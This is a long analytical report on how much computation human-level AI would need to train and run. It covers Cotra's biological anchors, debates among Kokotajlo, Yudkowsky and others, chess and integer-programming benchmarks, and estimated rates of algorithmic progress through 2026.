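The requirements so far are for running a finished system. Creating one can take far more computation. An H100, with about 10^15 operations per second, is fast enough to run a language model that needs 10^13. If training that model takes 10^26 FLOP, the same chip would need more than 3,000 years to do it. Companies therefore train on many chips at once. A cluster of 100,000 H100s working at 20% of their rated speed would finish in about two months.

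### Twenty years or 300 million

One way to compare creating a system with running it is to ask how long it must work before it has used as much computation as its training did. For people, the answer is about 20 years. As Byrnes points out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a brain does about 20 times as much computation while a newborn grows into a 20-year-old engineer as it does in one year of engineering. For AI, he quotes a figure of "several hundred million" years from Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation Open Philanthropy. The two figures differ by about seven orders of magnitude.

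Karnofsky's figure comes from Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog. He assumed that training a human-level AI takes 10^30 FLOP and running it takes 10^14 FLOP/s:

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

The developer could therefore use the training computers to run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky adapted both numbers from Cotra's estimates for the same foundation in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), where TAI means transformative AI. He chose values that fit AI arriving as early as 2036, and says Cotra's central estimates would make the ratio larger.

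Current language models are in between. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train and 10^13 FLOP/s to run would have to work for about 300,000 years. For these models, the ratio doesn't depend on size, because each token takes about three times as many operations in training as in running, however many parameters the model has:

working time in seconds = 3 × tokens read in training / tokens written per second

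The ratio is large because the models are trained on so much data before they are used. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra equates to about 3,000 years of human reading. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the computer game StarCraft, trained for the equivalent of 400,000 years, while professional players generally need a few years of practice.

Byrnes doesn't have a good explanation for why people need so much less. He mostly attributes it to differences between algorithms, but he also reports an argument by Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, that the brain is a huge network that stops training very early. Shulman says a network as large as the brain would ideally learn for millions of years, but early humans would have died of other causes long before that. The usual rule for language models, 20 tokens per parameter, gives a similar figure. By that rule,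 a network with 10^14 parameters should read 2×10^15 tokens, which takes about 20 million years at three tokens per second.

Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it is most of the explanation. He doesn't believe the brain's memory is large enough for the argument to work, and he thinks the argument fits poorly with evidence that people's skills level off. In his view, the cortex also learns too differently from a language model for the same rule to apply.

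If he is right that 10^14 operations per second is enough for an AGI, and if it could learn as a child does, 20 years of learning would take only 6×10^22 FLOP, a fifth of what training GPT-3 took. A thousand gaming cards could do that in about a week, but somebody would have to supply 20 years of experience that quickly, and nobody knows an algorithm that learns as a child does.

### Cotra's anchors

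Cotra estimated how much computation it would take, with 2020 methods, to train a model that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She derived six estimates from facts about biology, which she calls anchors, and gave each estimate a probability.

| Anchor | Main assumption | Median training FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Training takes about 1,000 times a brain's computation up to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
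| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback takes 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

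She left the remaining 10% for the possibility that training takes more than any of these.

The lifetime anchor assumes a brain that performs 10^15 operations per second for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, for a total of 10^24 FLOP. Cotra thought this was much too low. Training AlphaStar had already used 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million, so if ten times as much were enough, some company would probably have paid for it. Babies may also inherit useful assumptions from evolution, such as what faces look like, that a machine would have to learn. She raised the estimate about 1,000-fold, then to 10^28 FLOP after giving less weight to amounts of computation that companies could easily have afforded.

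For the three neural network anchors, she used this formula:

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

She assumed that the model would run at 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain, and have about 3×10^14 parameters. Trends in machine learning suggested that the number of data points needed to train a model grows as 1,700 × parameters^0.8, which gives about 6×10^14 for one this size.

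Cotra calls the seconds per data point the horizon, meaning how long it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. This is almost immediate when the model predicts the next word, but could take years when it runs a company. Each second of horizon adds about 6×10^30 FLOP, so the middle of the short range, 32 seconds, gives 2×10^32. Her stated medians are 2 to 20 times lower than direct multiplication gives, because she drew the inputs from wide ranges instead of using single values.

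Her case for long horizons was that a transformative model would have to pick up new skills as efficiently as a person, which standard training methods can't teach it to do. Engineers might therefore have to train a model to learn well. Evolution did this for animals, but each comparison of how well they learned took a generation, often months or years. Training a machine might need equally slow feedback.

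She used the same formula to explain why no AI of 2020 could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. With hour-long data points and a model of 3 billion parameters running at 10^11 FLOP/s, training would take 2×10^25 FLOP. That would have cost $200 million, and nobody had a good reason to spend that much.

There may be ways to avoid long horizons. People can often judge the first steps of a plan without waiting for the result, and a model could learn short steps of reasoning and then combine them. Cotra was so unsure how well this would work that she considered horizons from one second to several years plausible.

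The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but sets the parameter count at only 750 million, because evolution searched for compact genomes that grow into brains rather than for whole brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a network. A mouse's genome is about as large as a person's, so if genome size determined the cost, training a mouse-sized model to learn new games would have cost less than $3 million. She thought somebody would already have succeeded at that price.

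For evolution, she estimated that animals have had neurons for about 10^16 seconds. Roundworms called nematodes are so numerous that they do about as much computation as all people together, and they have probably been common for far longer. She therefore treated the average ancestor as a nematode:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s each = 10^41 FLOP

Summaries of the report give somewhat different numbers for the network anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* rounds them to 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36, while Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* gives 10^32 for the short horizon and 10^37 for the long one. These differences are small compared with Cotra's uncertainty. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, that her combined answer spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

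### Years of work for each budget

Dividing a training cost by a budget gives the time the training would take if the computer never stood idle.

| Training cost | At 10^4 per second | At 10^10 | At 10^22 | At 10^28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24: lifetime, before adjustment | 3 trillion years | 3 million years | 100 seconds | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 10^26: a large model of 2026 | 300 trillion years | 300 million years | 3 hours | 0.01 seconds |
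| 10^28: lifetime, after adjustment | 3×10^16 years | 30 billion years | 12 days | 1 second |
| 10^31: short horizon | 3×10^19 years | 30 trillion years | 30 years | 17 minutes |
| 3×10^33: genome | 10^22 years | 10^16 years | 10,000 years | 3.5 days |
| 3×10^34: medium horizon | 10^23 years | 10^17 years | 100,000 years | 5 weeks |
| 10^38: long horizon | 3×10^26 years | 3×10^20 years | 300 million years | 300 years |
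| 10^41: evolution | 3×10^29 years | 3×10^23 years | 300 billion years | 300,000 years |

The old PC with 10^10 operations per second can run a billion-parameter model faster than most people talk, but it could not have trained one of the good small models of 2026. Even a minimal training run, at 20 tokens per parameter, would take it 380 years. If human-level AI ever runs on such a machine, somebody with far more computing power will almost certainly have trained it.

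A computer performing 10^22 operations per second would finish today's largest training runs in hours, but it would need 30 years for Cotra's short-horizon anchor, or three years with Astral Codex Ten's rounded figure of 10^30 operations. At 10^28 operations per second, the same rounding shortens the times for the three network anchors to 100 seconds, 28 hours and 3 years.

Speed alone wouldn't be enough for the longest horizons. If a model has to operate for a year before anyone can judge it, training takes at least a year unless the model and its surroundings run faster than real time. Cotra expected a long-horizon model would have to run thousands of steps per second during training, with people judging only a tiny part of what it did.

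### Would a trillion times more computation be enough?

A machine running at 10^28 operations per second would perform about 10^36 FLOP in three years. Cotra assigns 65% of her probability to anchors with medians below that total, so by her estimate the machine would probably be enough, though this is far from certain.

In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked what researchers could have built in 2020 if they had suddenly had a trillion times more computation but no new ideas. A trillion times GPT-3's training is 3×10^35 FLOP, or about a year's work at 10^28 operations per second. He sketched five projects:

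- train a brain-sized network on a huge collection of games
- train a giant successor to GPT-3, then use trial and error to build software around it
- simulate evolution
- scan a brain and search for settings that make the simulation work
- design machines by running enormous numbers of engineering simulations

Kokotajlo at first thought it 90% likely that this much computation would be enough for AI that transforms the world, but lowered this to 80% after discussing it with others. One worry was that language models might stop improving with size (about 20% likely), which would probably make the first two projects fail but apparently not the other three. Another was that such AI might require long-horizon training whatever the method (about 10% likely), which would make all five fail.

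One reviewer objected that the examples describe the projects' inputs but not their results. The engineering project uses a million times more computation for simulations and another million times more to search through designs, but Kokotajlo doesn't say what it would invent. The reviewer also pointed out that researchers could already have tried a smaller version of the second project with GPT-3. Kokotajlo agreed that he could have argued more for the results. He had left this out mostly to save space, and partly because he was uneasy about publishing designs for AGI.

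Another critic wondered why nobody had first done the brain project with *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each, at 1.2 million operations per second per neuron, takes about 3×10^17 FLOP, or $3 at 2020 prices. Kokotajlo replied that each worm neuron may be harder to simulate than a human one, because the worm's genes can specify all 302 individually. He also noted that researchers in 2005 had used a similar search to produce some wormlike behaviour. The critic answered that even if the simulation were a hundred times harder, it would cost only $300. He expected such projects to fail because of details that nobody notices until they try, and thought that searching through all the possible details could use up any budget.

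The worm is good evidence that a lack of computation isn't always the obstacle. It is weaker evidence against the first two projects, which use methods that already worked in 2020.

Those projects might instead run out of data. By the usual rule, a 10^36 FLOP training run for a language model should use about 2×10^18 tokens, more than 200 million for every person alive. People have written far less than that. *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, written in 2021, suggests that simulations, or models competing with copies of themselves, could supply the rest. The question is then how much computation it takes to simulate a world rich enough to learn from.

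### The cost of rerunning evolution

Simulated evolution needs no human data, and evolution is the one process that has certainly produced human intelligence. Cotra thought it about 90% likely that as much computation as evolution used, or less, would be enough. She estimated that training AlphaStar to play StarCraft took less computation than the world's animals perform in a second.

But her 10^41 FLOP covers only nervous systems. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), Nuño Sempere objected that a computer would also have to simulate the environment in which the animals evolve. Cotra had argued in an appendix that this would probably take less computation than running the animals' brains, since programs that play video games need about as much computation as the games themselves. Video games, however, are much simpler than the world in which animals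 evolved.

Kokotajlo tried to work out how detailed the simulated world could be without greatly increasing the computation required. If simulating the environment took 4×10^24 operations per simulated second, it would increase Cotra's total by less than half. That would provide about 10^12 operations per second for each 10-metre by 10-metre square of the Earth's surface, comparable to a good graphics card. He thought this was probably enough for detailed physics. If each of 10^21 worms instead needed its own surroundings at 10^11 operations per second, the total would rise to 10^48 FLOP.

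Sempere wasn't convinced that the world divides so neatly into squares, because animals, water and air move between them. Another commenter said that better learning algorithms may do little to reduce the computation needed to simulate the environment. Kokotajlo considered these objections unimportant for forecasts, since he used evolution only as a loose upper limit. They matter more to anyone who treats 10^41 operations as enough to guarantee success.

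The figure of 10^45 sometimes given for evolution may come from a calculation by Ege Erdil, who converted energy into computation at the Landauer limit. It is not Cotra's. *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* replaces that limit with the efficiency of the human brain or body, which lowers the result by four to six orders of magnitude, to 6×10^40 or 2×10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's estimate. These are meant as upper limits on how much information living things processed. They don't settle Sempere's objection, because simulating something can take far more operations than one would estimate from its energy use.

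Engineers could save a lot of computation by improving on evolution. Cotra notes that populations were probably much larger than necessary, and that survival was a noisy test of intelligence because clever animals often die by accident. Kokotajlo wouldn't be surprised if such improvements saved six orders of magnitude, which would lower 10^41 to 10^35. On the other hand, intelligence may have evolved unusually quickly on Earth. Only a species that has evolved intelligence can ask how long it took, so a typical rerun could take much longer.

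A computer running at 10^28 operations per second would take about four months to perform 10^35 FLOP, the lowest of these estimates, and 3 trillion years to perform 10^48, the highest. So even a computer this fast wouldn't make human-level AI trivial to create by brute force unless the most optimistic savings are real.

### Training runs in 2026

Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. As backslashN points out, this covers the whole training process, including the later stages in which a model practises tasks. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the models below 10^26 FLOP are probably Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly 5.0, and that Opus 5.5 probably used more.

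Outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude models. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that training compute is a poorer guide to a model's abilities than people expected. He warned that laws covering only models above 10^26 FLOP could miss capable models, and Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

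A run of 10^26 FLOP is about 300 times GPT-3's training, far less than Kokotajlo's factor of a trillion. It is a hundred times the unadjusted lifetime anchor but a hundred-thousandth of Cotra's short-horizon anchor. The comparison is a little unfair to Cotra, because her figures assume 2020 methods and she expected better algorithms to halve them every two or three years. Still, her forecast of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052 now looks late to many forecasters.

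The results so far favour short horizons. Developers train language models mainly to predict the next token, then train them on problems such as mathematics and programming, where feedback often comes quickly. Yet the models finish software tasks that take people a day or more. Several researchers had told Cotra that next-token prediction might account for most of the computation used in training, and their view has held up well.

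But her argument for long horizons was mainly about learning new skills efficiently, which models still do poorly. If a model can't learn a job over several months, its performance doesn't show that training on short tasks can produce this ability. Human-level AI might therefore still require a much larger training run, or a different method.

At $2.50 an hour for an H100 running at 20% of its rated speed, 10^26 FLOP costs about $350 million, which is a large project but one many companies could pay for. At the same price, the short-horizon anchor would cost $35 trillion, nearly a third of the world's annual economic output.

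The operation count for a training run also excludes the experiments that developers need to find a good method. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Even at 20% of their rated speed, 4 million H100s would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a day and a half. The three companies could thus run many experiments for every model they release, while a newcomer without their findings would have to repeat much of that work.

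## How far better algorithms lower the requirement

The phone that played grandmaster chess in 2009 needed only a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's computing power, because programmers had learned which positions they could ignore. The requirement for human-level AI probably behaves in the same way. It is a function of what the builders know, so the margin defined at the start of this report can improve even if nobody makes a faster chip:

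margin = log10(supply / requirement at the current state of knowledge)

Tripling the supply of computing power has the same effect on the margin as cutting the requirement to a third. Forecasters therefore often combine the two gains into one quantity called effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the improvement in algorithms since a chosen date. If a company doubles its number of chips and finds a method that needs a third as much computation, its effective compute grows sixfold.

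### Nobody has the graph

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imagined debate between him and a series of forecasters, argues that we know almost nothing about how far better algorithms lower the hardware requirement. In his view, the arrival of AGI depends on how much hardware people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much hardware each level of knowledge requires. Available hardware is easy to plot, but nobody has a sensible unit for the knowledge, and nobody knows how much hardware any level of it requires. People can predict that the requirement will fall, because they seldom forget a more efficient way of doing something, but they can't predict how fast.

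Yudkowsky's main example is Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec then forecast human-level AI for about 2010, when a supercomputer would reach that speed. Yudkowsky doesn't much dispute the estimate for the brain, but he objects to deriving a date from it, because engineers' use of computation may differ from evolution's as much as their use of energy does.

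He does think the brain's figure is more likely to be too high than too low. Most neurons can fire no more than about 200 times per second, so anything a brain does in half a second takes at most about 100 successive steps. A chip can perform a billion successive steps in a second, so it can imitate many slow parts working in parallel and also run long chains of steps that slow parts couldn't finish in the same time. This is a good reason to expect savings, but it doesn't show whether they amount to a factor of ten or a billion.

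Several people replied that Yudkowsky had been unfair to Moravec. Christiano quoted the 1988 book, in which Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010 and a $1,000 home machine to do the same by 2030. Christiano read this as a forecast of transformative AI between those dates. Kokotajlo found a passage in the same book where Moravec predicted human equivalence in 40 years, in 2028. The writer Gwern Branwen added that Moravec treated cheap hardware as a precondition, after which researchers would still need time to find the right programs.

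Carl Shulman thought Moravec's methods looked pretty good, given how hard the problem is. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so he considered it reasonable for forecasters to focus mostly on hardware. Five years later, Moravec's methods look even better. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 review of Cotra's forecast on Astral Codex Ten, most current forecasts put AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Today's language models that do expert work also need about 10^13 operations per second to run, the number Moravec chose in 1988. Some of that agreement may be luck, since his calculation left out training, which now takes far more computation than running a model.

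The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy found a gap in Shulman's argument. Even if the number of researchers stays the same, their discoveries accumulate. She asked whether any reasonable amount of extra computation would let a classical chess-style search match DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, or let ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that rearranged its users' sentences, compete with GPT-3. If not, better hardware alone can't explain most of the progress in AI.

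Mark Xu, another participant, tried to reconcile the two views by suggesting that each algorithm improves greatly with more computation within a certain range of computing power, and hardly at all beyond it. A new algorithm may save little computation at first and matter mainly because it can make use of the next generation of computers. On this account, hardware could have driven progress even though the old programs could never have achieved the same results. Kosoy wondered why progress should stay smooth when one algorithm replaces another, and this part of the argument most needs evidence.

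### A world champion on a 1990s PC

Chess provides some evidence, because researchers can run new programs on old machines, or at least at their speed. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested Stockfish 8, a program from 2016. He had it play about 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older programs, varying how many positions it could examine to measure its strength at each speed. He then used old benchmarks to work out which computers had run at those speeds.

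On a good modern PC, Stockfish 8 has a rating of about 3,400 on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%. On a computer running 68 million instructions per second, its rating falls to 2,850, the same as Kasparov's. A 100-megahertz Intel 486 from 1994 could run about 70 million. So a home computer could have beaten the world champion three years before Deep Blue did, without a supercomputer or Deep Blue's 480 special chess chips. Hippke estimated that better software saved two to three orders of magnitude of computing power, equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

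He repeated the analysis a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using measured positions per second instead of instructions. That moved the date from 1994 to 1997. The PC programs of the time reached the same strength only in about 2006, so the gap was still around ten years. The table shows part of his result.

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
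| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

The dates are less certain than the ratings. The program reaches Kasparov's level at roughly 80,000 positions per move. Hippke lists a 386 from 1989 at 1,000 positions per second, so it would need about 80 seconds per move. Championship games allow around three minutes, so the software saving could be larger than he says. But he gave the program the same memory at every speed, and a real 386 had much less.

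The table also gives reason to doubt that human-level AI could run on a very slow computer. Searching a sixteenth as many positions lowers the rating by 97 points at the top of the table and by 899 at the bottom. Hippke found that the advantage of modern software shrinks on machines as old as the 386, because no algorithm can do much with so few operations. He guessed that the total saving in computation for chess would stay below a factor of 1,000. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, adapts even less well to slow machines, and it needed twice as much computation as Stockfish to reach a rating of about 3,000.

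How much computation better software saves also depends on the playing strength required. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed comparing modern programs with Fritz, which won the 1995 computer championship. From Hippke's results, he concluded that a modern program could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computation, whereas hardware had become more than a thousand times cheaper. By that standard, hardware mattered more. But software matters far more if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015, because the old programs can't make good use of the extra speed. Hippke ran into this problem in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), when he matched Rebel 6, an old program, against Stockfish on a modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so he couldn't measure how far behind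 Rebel was.

These tests concern how much computing a program needs to run, as does a longer record from integer programming, the mathematics behind problems such as scheduling airline crews. On fixed hardware, the time that the best commercial software needed to solve a standard set of problems halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. The software became roughly 700,000 times faster, far more than the 1,000-fold gain that Hippke expected in chess. Companies were paying to have these problems solved, and the software evidently had more waste to remove.

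### From 44-fold to sixfold a year

Most of the figures for machine learning measure the computation used in training. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI rebuilt six leading image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it could label photographs as well as AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months.

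Algorithms for language models have improved faster. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates a gain of about 20,000-fold in nine years, or threefold a year. The transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, accounts for about a sevenfold gain, or nearly two years of progress at that rate. The pace didn't clearly slow after the transformer appeared in 2017.

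Both studies ask how much computation it takes to reach a fixed score on one kind of task. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure general ability instead. Most tests are useful for only a few years, because early models fail everything and later ones get everything right. The researchers linked 38 tests through the models that had taken more than one of them, and so placed 179 models on a single scale. They then assumed that:

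capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra computation, and b is the quality of its algorithms. To estimate k, they used three families of LLaMA models, in which Meta had trained several sizes by the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the training computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of:

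e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Nobody has measured this gain precisely. The central estimate of sixfold per year depends heavily on k, and each family had only four models. One family implies a fourfold gain per year and another twentyfold, and the full range of uncertainty runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The researchers got about ninefold when they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones.

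### Gains that grow with the machine

The formula assumes, as Ho and his colleagues point out, that a new method changes only b and so saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, at many sizes. Transformers needed 7.9 times less computation than LSTMs to reach a modest accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times less to reach a stricter target. At the scale of the largest runs of 2017, they needed about 77 times less. Other changes, such as a better procedure for adjusting the parameters, saved about the same proportion at every size.

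Yudkowsky had used the same transition to argue against Cotra's assumption that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two or three years. If that were true, he said, methods from before the transformer should have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with only about twice as much computation. Methods from 2006, before deep learning, should have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computation AlphaGo used. He found both implausible, and the measured gap of up to 77-fold suggests that he was right about GPT-2. No similar measurement exists for Go, and the 2006 methods may not have reached professional level with any amount of computation.

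Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, works out how such gains distort the rates that AI companies report. He uses invented numbers:

- In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it uses new methods and 3×10^25 FLOP.
- To match the new model with the old methods, it would have needed 10^26 FLOP, so it reports a gain of about threefold.
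- But if it tries the new methods with only the 10^25 FLOP of the year before, the old ones can match the result with 2.5×10^25. At a constant scale, the gain is only 2.5-fold.

Davidson asks whether AI systems could improve themselves very rapidly without more chips. He considers the distortion small for that question, because companies probably compare methods every few months. It could be much larger when computing power is limited. Human-level AI at 10^10 operations per second needs methods that work well on a small machine, and most published rates come from the biggest machines. The billion-parameter models of 2026 are encouraging, but their developers trained them with far more computation than an old PC could ever supply.

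### Kaplan's account

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had driven the recent growth in what models can do more than computing power had. He published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its developers train it on tasks. He considers loss an excellent research tool but points out that it leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining.

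The omission matters because a researcher who looked only at loss would miss some improvements in capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which was trained to reason at length, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Conversely, METR estimates that loss at OpenAI has been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, without a comparable acceleration in capabilities, and nobody knows why.

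So there is no single rate of algorithmic progress, even for one company. Estimates of its share of overall progress also differ. The 2026 essay *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of perhaps 60% or 80%. If physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year, the share is a little under half when algorithms improve threefold a year and nearly 60% when they improve sixfold. A large share for algorithms is compatible with Kaplan's description of computing power as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers use a great deal of it to find out which new algorithms work.

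### Twelve orders of magnitude

If the requirement today were 10^22 operations per second, as for a detailed brain emulation, better algorithms would have to lower it by twelve orders of magnitude, or halve it about 40 times, to reach 10^10.

| Rate of improvement | Cost it was measured on | Years for twelve orders |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption: a halving every 2 to 3 years | Training | 80 to 120 |
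| Image recognition: a halving every 16 months | Training | 53 |
| Integer programming: a halving every 13 months | Running | 43 |
| Language models: threefold a year | Training | 25 |
| General capability: sixfold a year | Training | 15 |

Most of these rates measure reductions in training computation, but the budgets here are for running a system, which benefits less. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations, while writing one token takes 2N. If better methods cut training computation ninefold and the rule still holds, N falls only threefold, and so does the computation per token. A threefold yearly reduction in training computation therefore reduces running computation by a factor of about 1.7 a year, and a sixfold reduction lowers it by about 2.4. The 25 years at the threefold rate become 50, and the 15 years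 at the sixfold rate become 31.

As a rough check, the billion-parameter models that beat GPT-3 at arithmetic and simple programming represent a 175-fold saving per token in six years, or 2.4-fold a year. This is close to the previous figure, but the agreement is weak evidence because these models write out long chains of reasoning and their developers trained them on far more text than the rule suggests. For general knowledge, the saving is still less than 175-fold.

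The required reduction is also much smaller for work that language models can already do. Going from their 10^13 operations per second to 10^10 is a thousandfold reduction. It would take about 13 years if the computing power needed to run a model falls at the rate equivalent to threefold algorithmic progress a year, and about 8 years at the rate equivalent to sixfold. Nobody can make the same calculation for abilities that models still lack, because no existing system provides a starting point.

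### Why the line may not stay straight

Even for the work that models can do, the requirement can't fall forever. A system still has to take in its surroundings, as the 286 did, and the minimum computing power this takes depends on the job. Hippke says that no algorithm, however good, will drive a car on an Atari games console from the late 1970s. A machine performing 10^10 operations per second has more than 4,000 for each pixel of small black-and-white video. For high-definition video it has about 160 per pixel, which may be tight but could be enough.

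The need to store and look up facts also sets a minimum requirement, mainly for memory, that better algorithms will not remove. The minimum number of operations may be low, because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their stored parameters for each token. In 2021, Yudkowsky used this technique as an example of how new methods could make the old forecasts obsolete, though he said he didn't expect it to succeed. Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model, now uses only one in 27 of its parameters for each token.

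Gains may also run out before they reach any floor, because some, such as the switch from LSTMs to transformers, can happen only once. According to Astral Codex Ten, measured progress is an order of magnitude slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, than on hard ones, where much remains. If so, the requirement for a task that is hard today will fall more slowly once the task becomes easy. The figures of 25 and 15 years assume no such slowdown over twelve orders of magnitude of improvement, but the longest record for language models covers little more than four.

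The requirement could also drop suddenly. Switching from a brain emulation at 10^22 operations per second to a language model at 10^13 lowers it by nine orders of magnitude on the tasks that both can do, without any improvement to emulation. Yudkowsky's strongest point is that researchers look for the method that needs the least computing power, so a forecast based on one method is likely to overestimate the requirement unless that method turns out to be the most efficient one available.

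A smaller jump has probably happened already. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four measures of progress sped up when models that reason at length before answering arrived. Ho and his colleagues had found a similar change, with their capability scores rising 1.95 times as fast after April 2024. But when they tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time.

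AI may now be speeding up the search for better algorithms. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speedup. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. 凤凰网 reports that Sam McCandlish expects the pace to increase further as AI takes over more of this work, even if training runs stay about the same size.

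Whether such a process takes off depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Davidson describes this with a ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

If r is above 1, each improvement in the AI researchers leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows. Either way the rate changes, so a table with one constant rate per row is a poor guide. The scale-dependent gains described above make r look higher than it would be with constant computing power, and Davidson wants companies to publish the data that would show by how much.

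### How one assumption moved Cotra's forecast

Cotra's forecast is a good test of how much this matters, because she made her assumptions explicit six years ago and they can now be checked. In 2025 John Crox compared them, and those of a later version by Davidson, with data Epoch AI had since collected. According to Alexander's review, the forecasts assumed effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

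Each year, physical computation for the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold and algorithms improved threefold. The forecasts were fairly accurate about spending and chip prices but left out the trend towards longer training runs. Their biggest error was in the rate of algorithmic improvement, which they put at about 30% a year. On a logarithmic scale, that error accounts for roughly three-quarters of the difference between forecast and actual growth.

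A simplified version of her calculation illustrates the effect. The median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is eleven orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3's training used in 2020. Effective compute would close that gap in 20 years if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and in less than 11 if it grew 10.7-fold. Davidson's full model had given a median date of 2043, but when Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into it, the result was 2030.

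In a passage that Alexander quotes, Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of her model. She started from Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months and lengthened it, because researchers find it easier to improve performance on a narrow, well-defined test than on a task as broad as transforming the economy. Her reasoning was sensible, but image recognition to the standard of 2012 had become an easy task, and researchers at the frontier still had large savings to find.

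Alexander concludes that the method was sound but one bad input made the answer wrong. He thinks Cotra's choice of anchors mattered surprisingly little, because the extreme ones roughly cancel out. Keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the date. He also thinks Yudkowsky's prediction of a new paradigm has not come true so far. Models that reason at length were an important advance, but to Alexander they look like a change in the trend that is too small to matter much over twelve orders of magnitude.

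In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander described a different weakness that one of his readers, David Schneider-Joseph, had noticed. Cotra had estimated that human engineering was worse than the brain by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one. Her evidence included the energy efficiency of a 2017 chip and comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Hardly any of this has to do with the learning algorithms of 2020, so the same procedure would have given nearly the same estimate in 2000 or 2040.

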